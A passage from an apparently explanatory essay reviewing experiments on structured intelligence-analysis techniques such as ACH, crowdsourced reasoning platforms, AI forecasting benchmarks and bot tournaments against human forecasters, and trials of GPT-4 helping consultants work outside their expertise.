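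They can disagree when one hypothesis was much less likely than the other to begin with. Take an agency with 100,000 employees, of whom 100 leak secrets. One employee prints documents late at night, has debts and has failed to report a foreign contact. Suppose each of these things is true of 80% of leakers and 20% of everyone else, independently of the others. In an ACH matrix, all three items are inconsistent with innocence and none are inconsistent with leaking, so ACH ranks leaking as more likely.

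But all three things are true of about 51 of the 100 leakers (0.8³ is 51.2%) and about 799 of the 99,900 other employees (0.2³ is 0.8%). Of the roughly 850 people who fit the description, about 51 are leakers, so the chance that this employee is a leaker is about 6%.

An analyst could add a row saying that leakers are very rare, but it would add only 2 points against the leaking hypothesis, compared with 3 against innocence. Each clue multiplies the odds of leaking by four, so about five clues are needed to offset starting odds of 999 to 1 against. The rarity of leakers should therefore count about five times as much as one clue, but "very inconsistent" counts only twice as much as "inconsistent". The analyst could get the right ranking by rating the clues as less relevant, but ACH contains no instruction to do so. An AI model that filled in the matrix would make the same error even if each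 rating were good, because the error comes from adding the ratings up.

The ranking can also depend on how readily an analyst uses the strongest rating. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A, and that three items count somewhat more strongly against B. All of them give A five points. An analyst who uses "highly inconsistent" freely gives B six points and favours A. One who reserves it for extreme cases gives B three points and favours B, and one in between gives B five points and has a tie. (The paper swaps the first two verdicts.)

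### Experiments with analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half to learn ACH and then use it on a problem. The other half worked on the problem however they liked and were trained afterwards.

Analysts had to identify the tribe of a detainee from a fictional region with four tribes, the Acanda (5% of the population), Bango (20%), Conda (30%) and Dengo (45%). They knew 12 facts about him, such as that he was employed and under 40, and how common each was in every tribe. If the tribes had been the same size, he would have been slightly more likely to be Acanda (36%) than Conda (33%). With their actual sizes, Bayes' rule gives 8% for Acanda, 15% for Bango, 46% for Conda and 31% for Dengo. An analyst who neglected the tribes' sizes could therefore easily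 have chosen the wrong tribe.

| Measure | Without ACH | With ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between an analyst's probability and the right one | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.54 | 1.77 |
| Correlation between the analyst's ranking of the tribes and the right one | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Correlation between how useful the analyst rated each fact and how useful it was | 0.17 | 0.68 |

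The ACH group did worse on the first two measures, but with 25 people in each group, the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.13). Both groups ranked the hypotheses about equally poorly, which matters because defenders of ACH could say that its purpose is to rank hypotheses, not to produce exact probabilities.

ACH clearly helped analysts with one thing, recognising the facts that distinguished the tribes. But the analysts who were best at this were more accurate than the others only in the group without ACH. Mandel and colleagues did not expect this result and want it replicated. They suggest that ACH makes analysts look carefully at each piece of evidence but gives them a poor way to combine the evidence.

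Both groups would have done much better by ignoring all the facts and giving each tribe a 25% probability, which would have produced an average error of about 0.13. Using each tribe's share of the population as its probability would have reduced the error to about 0.10. The analysts had all the information they needed, so their main difficulty seems to have been with probability, which ACH does not teach.

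In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) studied the written workings of the same 50 people from the same experiment, so their paper is not a second test. The analysts trained in ACH did not follow all its steps, and the evidence on whether it reduced confirmation bias was mixed. A later paper, *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024), reports that 80% of the analysts without ACH training drew up a similar matrix unprompted. Most of the trained analysts counted evidence for a hypothesis as well as evidence against it, contrary to ACH's rules. The experiment thus compared two groups that worked in fairly similar ways, and it is better evidence about ACH as analysts use it than about ACH with every rule followed. Karvetski and Mandel add that the trained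 analysts were less likely to use the tribes' sizes.

### Tests with people outside intelligence

Karvetski and Mandel designed the graffiti exercise partly to answer a possible objection from defenders of ACH, that real intelligence never arrives as exact percentages. The exercise presented evidence in words such as "likely" and the codes that NATO uses to grade informants. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online, rather than analysts, and each participant judged six cases, with or without ACH.

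These cases had no right answers, so the researchers tested whether people's judgments were consistent with one another and with their own reading of the evidence. ACH made no detectable difference to most measures. In both groups, the probabilities of "gang member" and "street artist" added up to an average of between 1.13 and 1.21, depending on the case, instead of 1. The cases came in mirror-image pairs, and ACH users' answers differed slightly more within a pair than other people's (0.22 against 0.18, p = 0.051). ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. A claim they thought was as likely to be false as true still moved their scores about a third as much as a claim they were certain of.

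Other tests point the same way. According to Karvetski and Mandel, Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people see the evidence. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Maegherman and others gave 191 law students a criminal case and let them choose what further evidence to collect. Students who had learned ACH and students who had only read about cognitive bias both looked mainly for evidence that could clear the suspect, and the two groups ended up equally sure of his guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group used the matrix.

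In the most favourable result, Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that ACH reduced confirmation bias among non-analysts but not among analysts. This would suggest, if it were reliable, that a structured process helps people with the least training most. But the experiment's 24 participants, split into four groups, were too few to establish it, and the larger studies of graduates and law students did not find a similar benefit.

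ACH is meant to stop analysts from favoring supporting evidence, but most may not have that problem. Dhami and colleagues gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets four problems in which the best-looking hypothesis depended on how a person weighed the evidence. Two-thirds balanced the evidence for and against, 19% considered only the supporting evidence and 15% only the contrary evidence. In a separate experiment with 161 people at a British university, mostly students, 62% chose the hypothesis that wins if one counts only supporting evidence when the matrix had hypotheses in columns, as in ACH, compared with 39% when it had them in rows. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to read across one hypothesis at a time. The experiment used one problem with two hypotheses, so it needs repeating, but swapping the rows and columns would be an easy improvement if the result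 holds.

### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Mandel and colleagues also tried correcting the 50 analysts' probabilities afterward, which requires no knowledge of the subject. The detainee had to belong to exactly one tribe, so each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 1. The researchers replaced them with the nearest four numbers that add up to 1. For example, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 add up to 1.2, so the correction takes 0.05 off each. The correction reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15 and removed nearly all of the difference between the analysts with and without ACH. Dividing each number by the analyst's total instead reduced the error to 0.13.

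Averaging the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below its starting value. Averaging within groups of three produced most of the gain.

These improvements only made the analysts about as accurate as simple alternatives. Dividing each analyst's probabilities by their total made the typical analyst about as accurate as someone who gave each tribe 25%, and the average of 50 analysts was about as accurate as using the tribes' population shares as the probabilities. Averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount, so most of the gain from averaging came from cancelling out noise. But the analysts' average did contain some real knowledge, because it ranked the tribes better as the group grew, and the average of random answers did not.

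Another correction moves overly cautious forecasts away from 50%. Mandel and Barnes found that analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident and that this correction, which the Good Judgment Project also applied to its crowds' forecasts, removed much of the bias. The graffiti exercise showed the same caution. Once probabilities that added up to more than 1 were corrected, people's estimates were on average 13 percentage points from 50%, while their own reading of the evidence implied 33 points. An agency needs numerical probabilities and a record of outcomes to know how far to move its forecasts, but most intelligence organisations still prefer to express likelihood in words.

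### CREATE and the SWARM platform

ACH is a single technique designed for one analyst. In 2017 IARPA, which had run the forecasting tournament, began a programme called CREATE (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation) to find out whether software could improve reasoning by combining structured techniques with the work of many people. *Intelligence analysis in multidisciplinary teams* (Wright, 2020), a University of Melbourne thesis, reports that IARPA funded four teams of developers and kept only one, from Melbourne, for the second phase. The programme ended in February 2020 without its planned third phase.

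Usually one analyst drafts a report and colleagues comment on it, so the report is built around that analyst's view. On Melbourne's platform, SWARM, a whole team sees the problem, shares sources, discusses them in a chat and drafts competing reports, which members edit and rate. Everyone uses an animal pseudonym, such as "quokka46", so that rank doesn't decide whose argument wins. The developers also taught their own technique, Contending Analyses, but teams could use any method. Working independently, Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2018) concluded from their own experiments that a light structure supports reasoning better than a rigid one.

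Tim van Gelder, who led the Melbourne laboratory, and his colleagues published the main test of SWARM in *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020). They compared reports that groups of professional analysts wrote on the platform with reports that the analysts wrote using their organisations' normal methods. The platform reports scored 1.37 standard deviations higher for quality of reasoning. If the scores were normally distributed, a platform report would score higher than an ordinary one about 83% of the time.

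This effect is very large, which makes it more likely that some benefit is real. But the people who built the platform also ran the test, and they tested a whole package at once. The gain could have come from the structured technique, the anonymity, the choice between several drafts, or more people working on each report. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the poor results for ACH, and it is weak evidence that structured techniques work in general.

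A small pilot that Wright ran with Australian government staff found no such gain. Two teams of seven each wrote one report with their usual methods and one on SWARM. An expert marked the reports on the US intelligence community's rating scale, which has eight criteria worth up to 3 points each. Both ordinary reports got 11 out of 24, and the SWARM reports got 12 and 7. On the platform, the team whose SWARM report got 7 had rated its readiness at 91 out of 100 on average, while the other team had rated its own at 85. Wright saw participants steering these ratings near the deadline to get their preferred report submitted. Four reports are too few to measure the platform's effect, but the ratings are a reason not to treat a team's confidence in its own work as a sign of quality.

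### The public against organisations

Van Gelder says in the University of Melbourne's *Crowd power makes sense of the unfathomable* that teams from the general public produced "some of the best analytical work" when the Melbourne laboratory tested the platform.

In the laboratory's 2020 Hunt Challenge, thirteen teams of volunteers from the public (315 people) competed with seven teams from government bodies and companies (100 people). The first two problems concerned terrorism in South-East Asia and the likely number of pirate attacks over a set period. Three trained assessors marked each report on the same US scale, and the public teams averaged 19.05 points, compared with 17.45 for the organisations' teams.

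The laboratory then put the 97 most active and helpful volunteers into five "super-teams" and set two more problems, on corporate espionage and a fictional kidnapping in Melbourne. The super-teams averaged 21.8 points and the organisations 18.63. Four of the five super-teams scored higher than the organisations.

People who don't work in intelligence can write reports that trained assessors mark as highly as those of professional teams. It is unclear how much of this is due to the platform and how much to the volunteers' ability. The organisations chose their own members, and Wright does not say how many were working analysts. The public teams averaged 24 people and the super-teams about 19, compared with 14 for the organisations' teams. Volunteers could spend as long as they liked, while a third of the organisations' members who answered a survey said their employers had not given them enough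 time. Two organisations dropped out before the last problem as COVID-19 spread. The public teams' scores also varied a great deal, with 10 points between the best and the worst.

The problems may have favoured outsiders. Part of the terrorism problem was working out where photographs had been taken, and the kidnapping was a logic puzzle with planted flaws. A specialist on a country would have more of an advantage on a question about its government's intentions.

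### Better reasoning and correct conclusions

In both the platform's main test and the Hunt Challenge, judges rated the quality of each report's reasoning without checking whether its conclusions came true. On the US scale, reports earn marks for describing the quality of sources, stating uncertainty, separating evidence from assumptions, considering alternatives, relevance, clear logic and useful graphics. One criterion concerns accurate judgements, but it is worth only 3 of the 24 points. Wright adds that van Gelder himself has pointed to problems with the scale's reliability and validity.

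Some of the Melbourne researchers later studied how well the quality of an argument's reasoning predicts whether its answer is correct. In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) collected 279 written arguments from teams of 5 to 21 people who had worked on problems with known answers, including logic puzzles, probability questions and finding where a photograph was taken. Raters saw two arguments about the same problem and chose the better justified. When one team's answer was more accurate than the other's, 218 online workers chose that team's argument 62.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People who taught or researched logic and critical thinking chose it 74.4% of the time.

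A well-reasoned report is therefore more likely to be right, but even skilled judges of reasoning preferred the less accurate answer about a quarter of the time. Good reasoning is probably a weaker sign of accuracy in real intelligence work, because most of the problems contained everything needed to solve them, so raters could partly check the answer as they read the argument. Readers of an intelligence report usually can't do this, and an argument based on a false source can still be well reasoned.

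Raters in this study also tended to prefer arguments from larger teams. That makes it more plausible that team size explains some of the public's lead in the Hunt Challenge.

### The case for transparency

Supporters of structured techniques also claim benefits other than accuracy. IARPA says the techniques can reveal an argument's underlying logic and unstated assumptions. Heuer argued that an ACH matrix helps specialists in different subjects work together and can show exactly where analysts disagree. For example, the three imaginary analysts who rank A and B differently would seem, from their rankings alone, to disagree about the whole case, but their matrices would show that they differ only over how strongly three items count against B.

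The matrix could also be useful when the analyst is not a domain expert, because a specialist can check it for a bad rating or a missing hypothesis. If the specialist sees only the conclusion, they have to redo the work to check it. This benefit doesn't depend on the scoring rule, so an analyst could keep the matrix and calculate the probabilities with Bayes' rule instead.

An ACH matrix lets a reader check an analyst's reasoning only if it records how the analyst really reached the conclusion, and the British experiment gives some reason to doubt that it does. The analysts who used ACH departed from its rules, and according to Karvetski and Mandel, their final conclusions were less likely than other analysts' to match the judgments they had just made. The sample was small, but a reader who treats the matrix as the analyst's real reasoning may be checking something that had little to do with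 the conclusion.

Researchers could also test transparency by planting errors in a set of reports, giving some readers the matrix and others only the text, and counting the errors each group finds. The ACH experiments described here measured the judgments of the people who did the analysis, so they don't show whether the technique helps readers.

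## How much does AI add to a non-expert's forecasts?

An AI model can guide a person through a structured process such as ACH, or do the whole process itself and return a number. The person may benefit much more from one than from the other.

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people from a paid-survey site a chatbot to consult while making their own forecasts on six questions about future events. Participants earned $5 and could win another $100 for accuracy. One group's assistant ran on GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, with instructions based on superforecasters' habits of breaking problems into parts, distinguishing degrees of doubt and looking for errors in their reasoning. A second group's assistant had instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before. The control group had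 a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

Both assistants made people 24 to 28% more accurate than the control group. The researchers had expected the assistant with good instructions to help more, but the one built to give poor advice helped about as much. One of the six questions seems to explain this. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% over the control group and the poor one by 29%. The researchers found this outlier only after seeing the data, so the result without that question is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

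The study does not establish why people improved. The control group's model was weaker and gave no probabilities, so the other participants may have gained from better information or simply from having a number to copy. Six questions is also a very small sample, however many people answer them. If the stronger models happened to lean toward the correct outcome on two or three, everyone who followed their advice would have improved. The researchers also tested whether less skilled forecasters gained most and whether a shared assistant made the crowd's average forecast less accurate, and the data did not consistently support either idea.

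The result is now mainly of historical interest, because models in 2024 were not good forecasters by themselves. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which introduced ForecastBench, reported that GPT-4 Turbo and its best rivals did only about as well as the median forecast of the untrained public, and clearly worse than superforecasters. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives more recent scores on the same benchmark: 62.8 for an ordinary human forecast, just over 61 for general-purpose models without special tuning, and 68.8 for the best specialised systems. A non-expert who copies a leading system's answer would now usually beat one who works alone.

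### Inside a forecasting scaffold

Much of what developers know about building these systems comes from Metaculus's public tournaments for forecasting programs, or bots. In May 2026 Metaculus summarised eleven of its own analyses and about 80 outside papers and posts. One analysis compared bots' scores with 39 developers' survey answers about their methods. With so many methods and so few bots, some of the correlations will be due to chance. Good developers also probably do several useful things at once, which makes it hard to separate the effects of each method.

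One question in a 2026 tournament was whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. A scaffold might have a model break this into smaller questions, such as whether the company has hired banks and how long firms usually take to file after that, and search for the answers. The better systems search in rounds, using what they find to decide what to look for next. In a live test of one system, the AIA Forecaster, removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times as high. Bots that drew on more sources tended to score better (a correlation of 0.42), but no single search service was consistently best over three seasons.

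The scaffold then filters out irrelevant or outdated material. Misreading what remains can lead to bad forecasts. Developers describe bots that mistook an open question for a settled one and answered with near certainty, and one bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a mistake about units.

The instructions for the forecast itself can be short. Metaculus enters plain bots that send a model one prompt and a news summary. The model has to give the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and a scenario for each answer before it gives a probability. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. The Good Judgment Project taught its volunteers a similar method in an hour. More elaborate scaffolds calculate base rates explicitly. In the 2025 survey, 40% of the top 15 prize winners said they did this, compared with 7% of the lower half.

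Most scaffolds repeat the forecast several times, often with different models, and 86% of the survey's winners combined the results. The developer of the best open-source bot added Grok, xAI's model, because its errors were less similar to the other models' errors. In the spring 2026 tournament, teams of two to ten top bots did about equally well, but accuracy fell as more and weaker bots were added.

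The simplest way to combine the forecasts is to take the median. Some systems instead have another model read the competing arguments, search again on the points in dispute and give a final forecast. This second method did better than a single forecast in two rounds of ForecastBench. Having one model play several characters who argue with each other brought little or no improvement in two small tests.

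Recalibration corrects forecasts that are consistently too cautious or too confident. The usual method, Platt scaling, raises the odds to a power *a*, as in the extremising formula, then multiplies them by a constant *c* to correct a lean towards "yes" or "no". Suppose a bot's forecasts are too cautious and lean towards "yes", so that the best values are *a* = 1.5 and *c* = 0.74. A forecast of 80% has odds of 4 to 1. These become 4^1.5 × 0.74, or about 5.9 to 1, which is 86%. A forecast of 30% falls to 17%. Metaculus found that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 on average. For comparison, the gap between GPT-4.5 and superforecasters on ForecastBench in October 2025 was 0.02.

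Many scaffolds cap extreme answers, for example by never going above 98%. Metaculus's scores depend on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Raising a forecast from 98% to 99.9% adds about 2 points if the event happens and subtracts about 300 if it doesn't, so it improves the expected score only if such forecasts fail less than about once in 160 times. A model can easily fail more often than that by misreading news stories or questions. Among the survey's winners, capping had the strongest correlation with the score (0.48).

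### Better scaffolds or better models

In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best scaffolded bots running GPT-5 beat a plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Plain bots were improving by about 0.9 points a month as new models came out, so Metaculus estimated that a good scaffold improved forecasts about as much as nine months of model progress. The same figures give a range of roughly six to twelve months. They probably overstate the benefit of scaffolding a little, because the five best of many bots will have had some luck. But Metaculus's plain bots already get a news summary and combine five forecasts, so the estimate leaves out the benefit of those steps.

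Scaffolding has not made up for using an older model. In the first four tournaments, the choice of model mattered most, and simple bots on the newest models reached the top five. Automated attempts to write better prompts could not bring weaker models up to the level of the best. Scaffolds began to make a visible difference once nearly all developers (34 of the 39 surveyed) were using a leading model. Metaculus's plain bots reached the top ten in each of the first four tournaments and again in autumn 2025, but none did in spring 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts ordinary ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems, which is consistent with the tournament estimate.

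People who built a bot in their spare time did surprisingly well. Among the 39 developers, hours spent were almost unrelated to scores (a correlation of 0.08, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.24 to 0.39). The ten best bots took between under 40 hours and more than four months of full-time work to build. Some effort clearly mattered, because most developers who won nothing had spent very little time, while everyone who reported at least 80 hours won some prize money.

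These hobbyists could write software, so they were not beginners, but no one could be an expert on all the topics they faced, which ranged from elections and epidemics to cryptocurrency and nuclear risk. This is strong evidence that, for short-term questions with clear answers, a software process can replace a person's own knowledge of the field. The knowledge comes mainly from the model's training data and the reporting it retrieves.

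### Are AI systems level with superforecasters?

Several early claims of parity came from backtests, in which a system "forecasts" events that have already happened. The outcome can leak in through search results or the model's training data. Telling the model to pretend it does not know the outcome doesn't prevent this, and Metaculus cites a study in which doing so left a 52% gap in Brier scores. ForecastBench avoids leakage by asking about events that have not happened yet.

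In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute described the top systems on ForecastBench as level with superforecasters, meaning that it could not rule out equal accuracy. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, about 0.15 for xAI's and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. These results don't prove equal accuracy, since a test with limited data would also miss a modest difference. The institute had earlier extrapolated that parity would come around November 2026.

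Half the benchmark consists of "dataset questions", which software generates from series such as share prices and counts of violent incidents. These questions suit a program that can quickly look up many figures, and AI systems had caught up with superforecasters on them by May. "Market questions" come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and more often concern one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions too.

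ForecastBench's index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. The superforecasters' 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, and the public's 62.8 to 0.138. Harford remarks that all these scores are closer to the 50 that someone would get by always answering 50% than to a perfect 100. But some events can't be predicted from any evidence, so no forecaster could get close to 100.

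The superforecasters' figure comes from 39 people who answered once, in July 2024. Good Judgment, which also objects to the date, says they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas its superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise. A gain as large as the 10% from teamwork in the original tournament would lift 68.9 to about 70.5, above every AI system. The true gain would probably be smaller, because the benchmark uses the group's median, which already provides some of the benefit of combining forecasts. Even a small gain would matter, though, because only 0.1 points separate the superforecasters from the best system.

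Good Judgment also objects that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are not the sort of problem decision-makers bring to it. The company sells superforecasters' work, which is a reason to check its claims, but these facts are not in dispute.

### The copier line

Good Judgment's most serious objection is that models may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for every market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that a forecaster who simply repeated the price would score 70.9 on the market half of the benchmark. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than that, and none scored significantly better once Dominus corrected for having run 527 tests.

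Cassi's system, at 76.6, and the superforecasters, at 75.6, came closest. Each beat the price when tested alone (p = 0.004 and 0.017), and Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That argument holds for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's standard of comparison from the beginning. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out for leading the same leaderboard, because luck may have helped it reach the top.

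Ordinary models forecast much better when they are given the market price. ForecastBench ran its own plain models on the same questions with and without the price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is barely better than always answering 50%. These models had no news search, so a good scaffold would do better. Still, a system's score on market questions may be a poor guide to how well it would do on a question that has no market, such as Alexander's question about colds.

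None of this shows that AI systems are worse than superforecasters, who also saw the prices and sometimes referred to them in their explanations. Dominus warns that a forecast close to the price is not proof of copying, but the closeness does suggest that AI systems and superforecasters may both be only slightly better than a price anyone can look up. Some recent evidence suggests superforecasters can beat the market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that they had an average Brier score of 0.086 on 16 contests, against 0.101 for the prediction market. But polls tend to miss in the same direction across races on the same night, so the 16 races amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests, and the comparison did not include an AI system.

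A new round of human forecasts would address some of these objections, and the Forecasting Research Institute promised one for autumn 2026. Harford wrote in an October column that the forecasts were still coming in, and no results had appeared by early December.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes tournaments that compare bots with human forecasters each season. A team of "Pros", forecasters Metaculus picks by hand, answers some of the same questions as the bots, which cannot see the Pros' answers. For spring 2026, the organisers chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions did not affect which bots were on the team. They then compared the ten Pros' combined forecasts with those of the ten bots.

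The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column shows what the average score would mean on a yes-or-no question where the Pros gave the actual outcome a 70% chance.

| Season | Bots' score against Pros | Could chance explain the gap? | Bots' probability if the Pros gave 70% |
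|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | No | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | Yes | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | No | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | No | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | Yes | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Yes | 70% |

The bots made no visible progress against the Pros for a year, then almost caught up. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, which is not evidence that either team was better but doesn't rule out a modest difference. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4.

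Nine of the ten individual Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer, although with 274 bots in the field, one could easily have come first by luck. Combining the bots improved their performance, since the best one alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team in spring. Wilson also found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 in summer, much worse than the ten best, so a non-expert who averages whatever systems are available would lose much of the benefit.

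The Pros use AI models too, so this compares AI systems working alone with skilled people who may also use AI. By summer 2026, adding ten of the best human forecasters did not measurably improve the team's overall performance, and ordinary people would presumably add less.

The Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots, gives a sense of what a non-expert could get from AI with very little effort. In spring 2026, one of Metaculus's plain bots came 33rd out of 1,130 participants. Most participants answer few questions, though, and the bot was only 33rd of the 54 who answered at least three-quarters of the questions. Preseen's scaffolded system came third.

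### What the person still adds

Robert de Neufville, an experienced forecaster who works with Preseen, used to think that models lacked the judgement for social and political questions. He explains why he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). He now thinks people often rely on judgement because the proper research would take too long. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He estimates that a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

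Many people instinctively average the AI's forecast with their own, which can be less accurate than using the AI's forecast alone. Suppose the AI is typically 10 percentage points from the true chance and the person 20, and that their errors are unrelated. The average will typically be off by about 11 points. The best weighting gives the person's forecast only 20% and reduces the error to about 9 points. If the person's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the AI's, which is likely if they formed their view by reading its answer, the best weight for their forecast is zero.

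The case is different for a person who knows something the system could not find, as domain experts sometimes do. Good Judgment keeps people involved in its work for clients and says AI models have not matched superforecasters in that work, though it admits the sample is small.

Non-experts can still catch mistakes that take more care than expertise to spot. In the 2025 survey, 66% of the prize-winning developers read their bots' logs, and several found errors in units and dates that way. De Neufville lists other weaknesses: systems cannot open some web pages, sometimes misapply probability, are sometimes too confident, and miss connections that another forecaster would see. Missed connections are the hardest of these for a non-expert to notice.

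Somebody also has to decide what to ask and what to do with the answer. A person who leaves the forecasting to AI may learn less about why an event is likely and what would change that. De Neufville thinks decision-makers need to know these things as well as the probability. Harford compares it to having a model write an essay, which lets the writer avoid thinking the subject through. He also cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Someone who only reads the final number would probably not get that benefit.

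### Questions that never resolve

Every score so far comes from questions with a deadline and an observable answer, but many of the questions that matter for a decision have neither. Alexander gives the example of a conditional forecast about how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won the next election. If they lose, the forecast can't be scored. For a condition with a 20% chance, four out of five such forecasts would be unscorable. Comparisons of two policies are even harder to score, because a government adopts only one and nobody sees what the other would have done.

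AI systems will readily answer such questions, and several forecasting companies offer this as a feature. But about a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions and found that the models of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI systems were still behind superforecasters on these questions and would not say whether the systems were better than an average intelligent person. The institute is working on a new test.

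An accurate conditional forecast may not tell a decision-maker what effect an event would have. For example, voters may turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad, and it may then stay bad. A forecaster would be right to say that a weak economy is more likely if the Democrats win, but this would not show that their victory caused it. One remedy is to make separate forecasts for every combination of earlier circumstances, such as whether there is a war or whether prices are rising, and compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask people to forecast but manageable for an AI system. At least one company does something like this, but no study has measured how well it works.

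The method also depends on choosing the right circumstances to hold constant. The list must include whatever affects both the election and the economy, but leave out things the election itself changes, such as tax law, because holding those constant would hide part of the effect. Telling the two apart requires understanding how the economy works. A scaffold with the wrong list would still produce a precise-looking number, and a non-expert would have no track record to check it against.

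The Forecasting Research Institute has partly got around this by using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can replay the same game many times, or load a saved position, change one thing and see what happens, so they can score causal forecasts directly. Real countries are harder to forecast than a game, but Alexander hopes that accuracy will drop by a similar amount in both when forecasters move from ordinary questions to conditional and causal ones.

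## Can AI let people do skilled work outside their own occupation?

Someone who wants a forecast can simply copy an AI system's probability. Most skilled work produces a program, a report or a recommendation, and a person usually does part of the job even with AI. Economists and management researchers have run randomised trials to test how well people can use AI to do work they never trained for.

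### The case for optimism

*AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), by the MIT labour economist David Autor, makes the best-known argument that AI can open expert work to more people. In a companion paper, *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor says that computers steepened economic hierarchies, though they were expected to flatten them by giving everyone information. He explains that information is only an input to decisions, and elite experts went on making the decisions. He thinks AI is different because it can combine information and rules with acquired experience to help with the decision itself, so more workers could take on some tasks now reserved for doctors, lawyers, software engineers and professors.

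Autor has in mind workers with "complementary knowledge", which would include a nurse making some of a doctor's decisions but probably not a software developer making them. He calls his thesis "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible", so a trial in which AI fails to help people doesn't refute it. Such a trial can still show how much complementary knowledge people need.

### The jagged frontier

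*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) studied consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) who were given GPT-4 in 2023. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven limit of what AI can do. Of two tasks that look equally hard to a person, one may be within that limit and the other beyond it. The working paper came out in September 2023, two and a half years before the journal version, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

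The 758 consultants first did a task without AI. The researchers then assigned them at random to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after some training in writing prompts.

About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market, answering 18 questions that ranged from first ideas to a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 did this kind of work well. Graders' scores averaged 4.4 out of 10 for consultants without AI, 5.7 for those with it and 5.9 for those who had also had the training. AI users also answered 12% more of the questions and worked 25% faster. Consultants who had done worse on the first task gained most.

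The other half had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and notes from interviews with company insiders. Details in the notes changed the answer, and GPT-4 got it wrong if a consultant simply pasted everything in.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
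| Rating for coherence and persuasiveness (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Average time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

The training may have made things worse, though the gap between the two AI groups could be chance (p = 0.08). The ratings are more worrying because wrong recommendations written with AI got about 7 points, while right ones written without it got about 6. The graders did not know the right answer and judged only how clear and convincing each recommendation was, and a client who chose between the two on that basis would have picked the wrong one.

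The researchers used only one task of this kind and adjusted it until GPT-4 failed, so the experiment doesn't show how often such tasks come up in real work. The consultants were also working in their own field, so the experiment is evidence that AI can mislead people who know the work, but it provides little direct evidence about non-experts.

### Consultants doing data science

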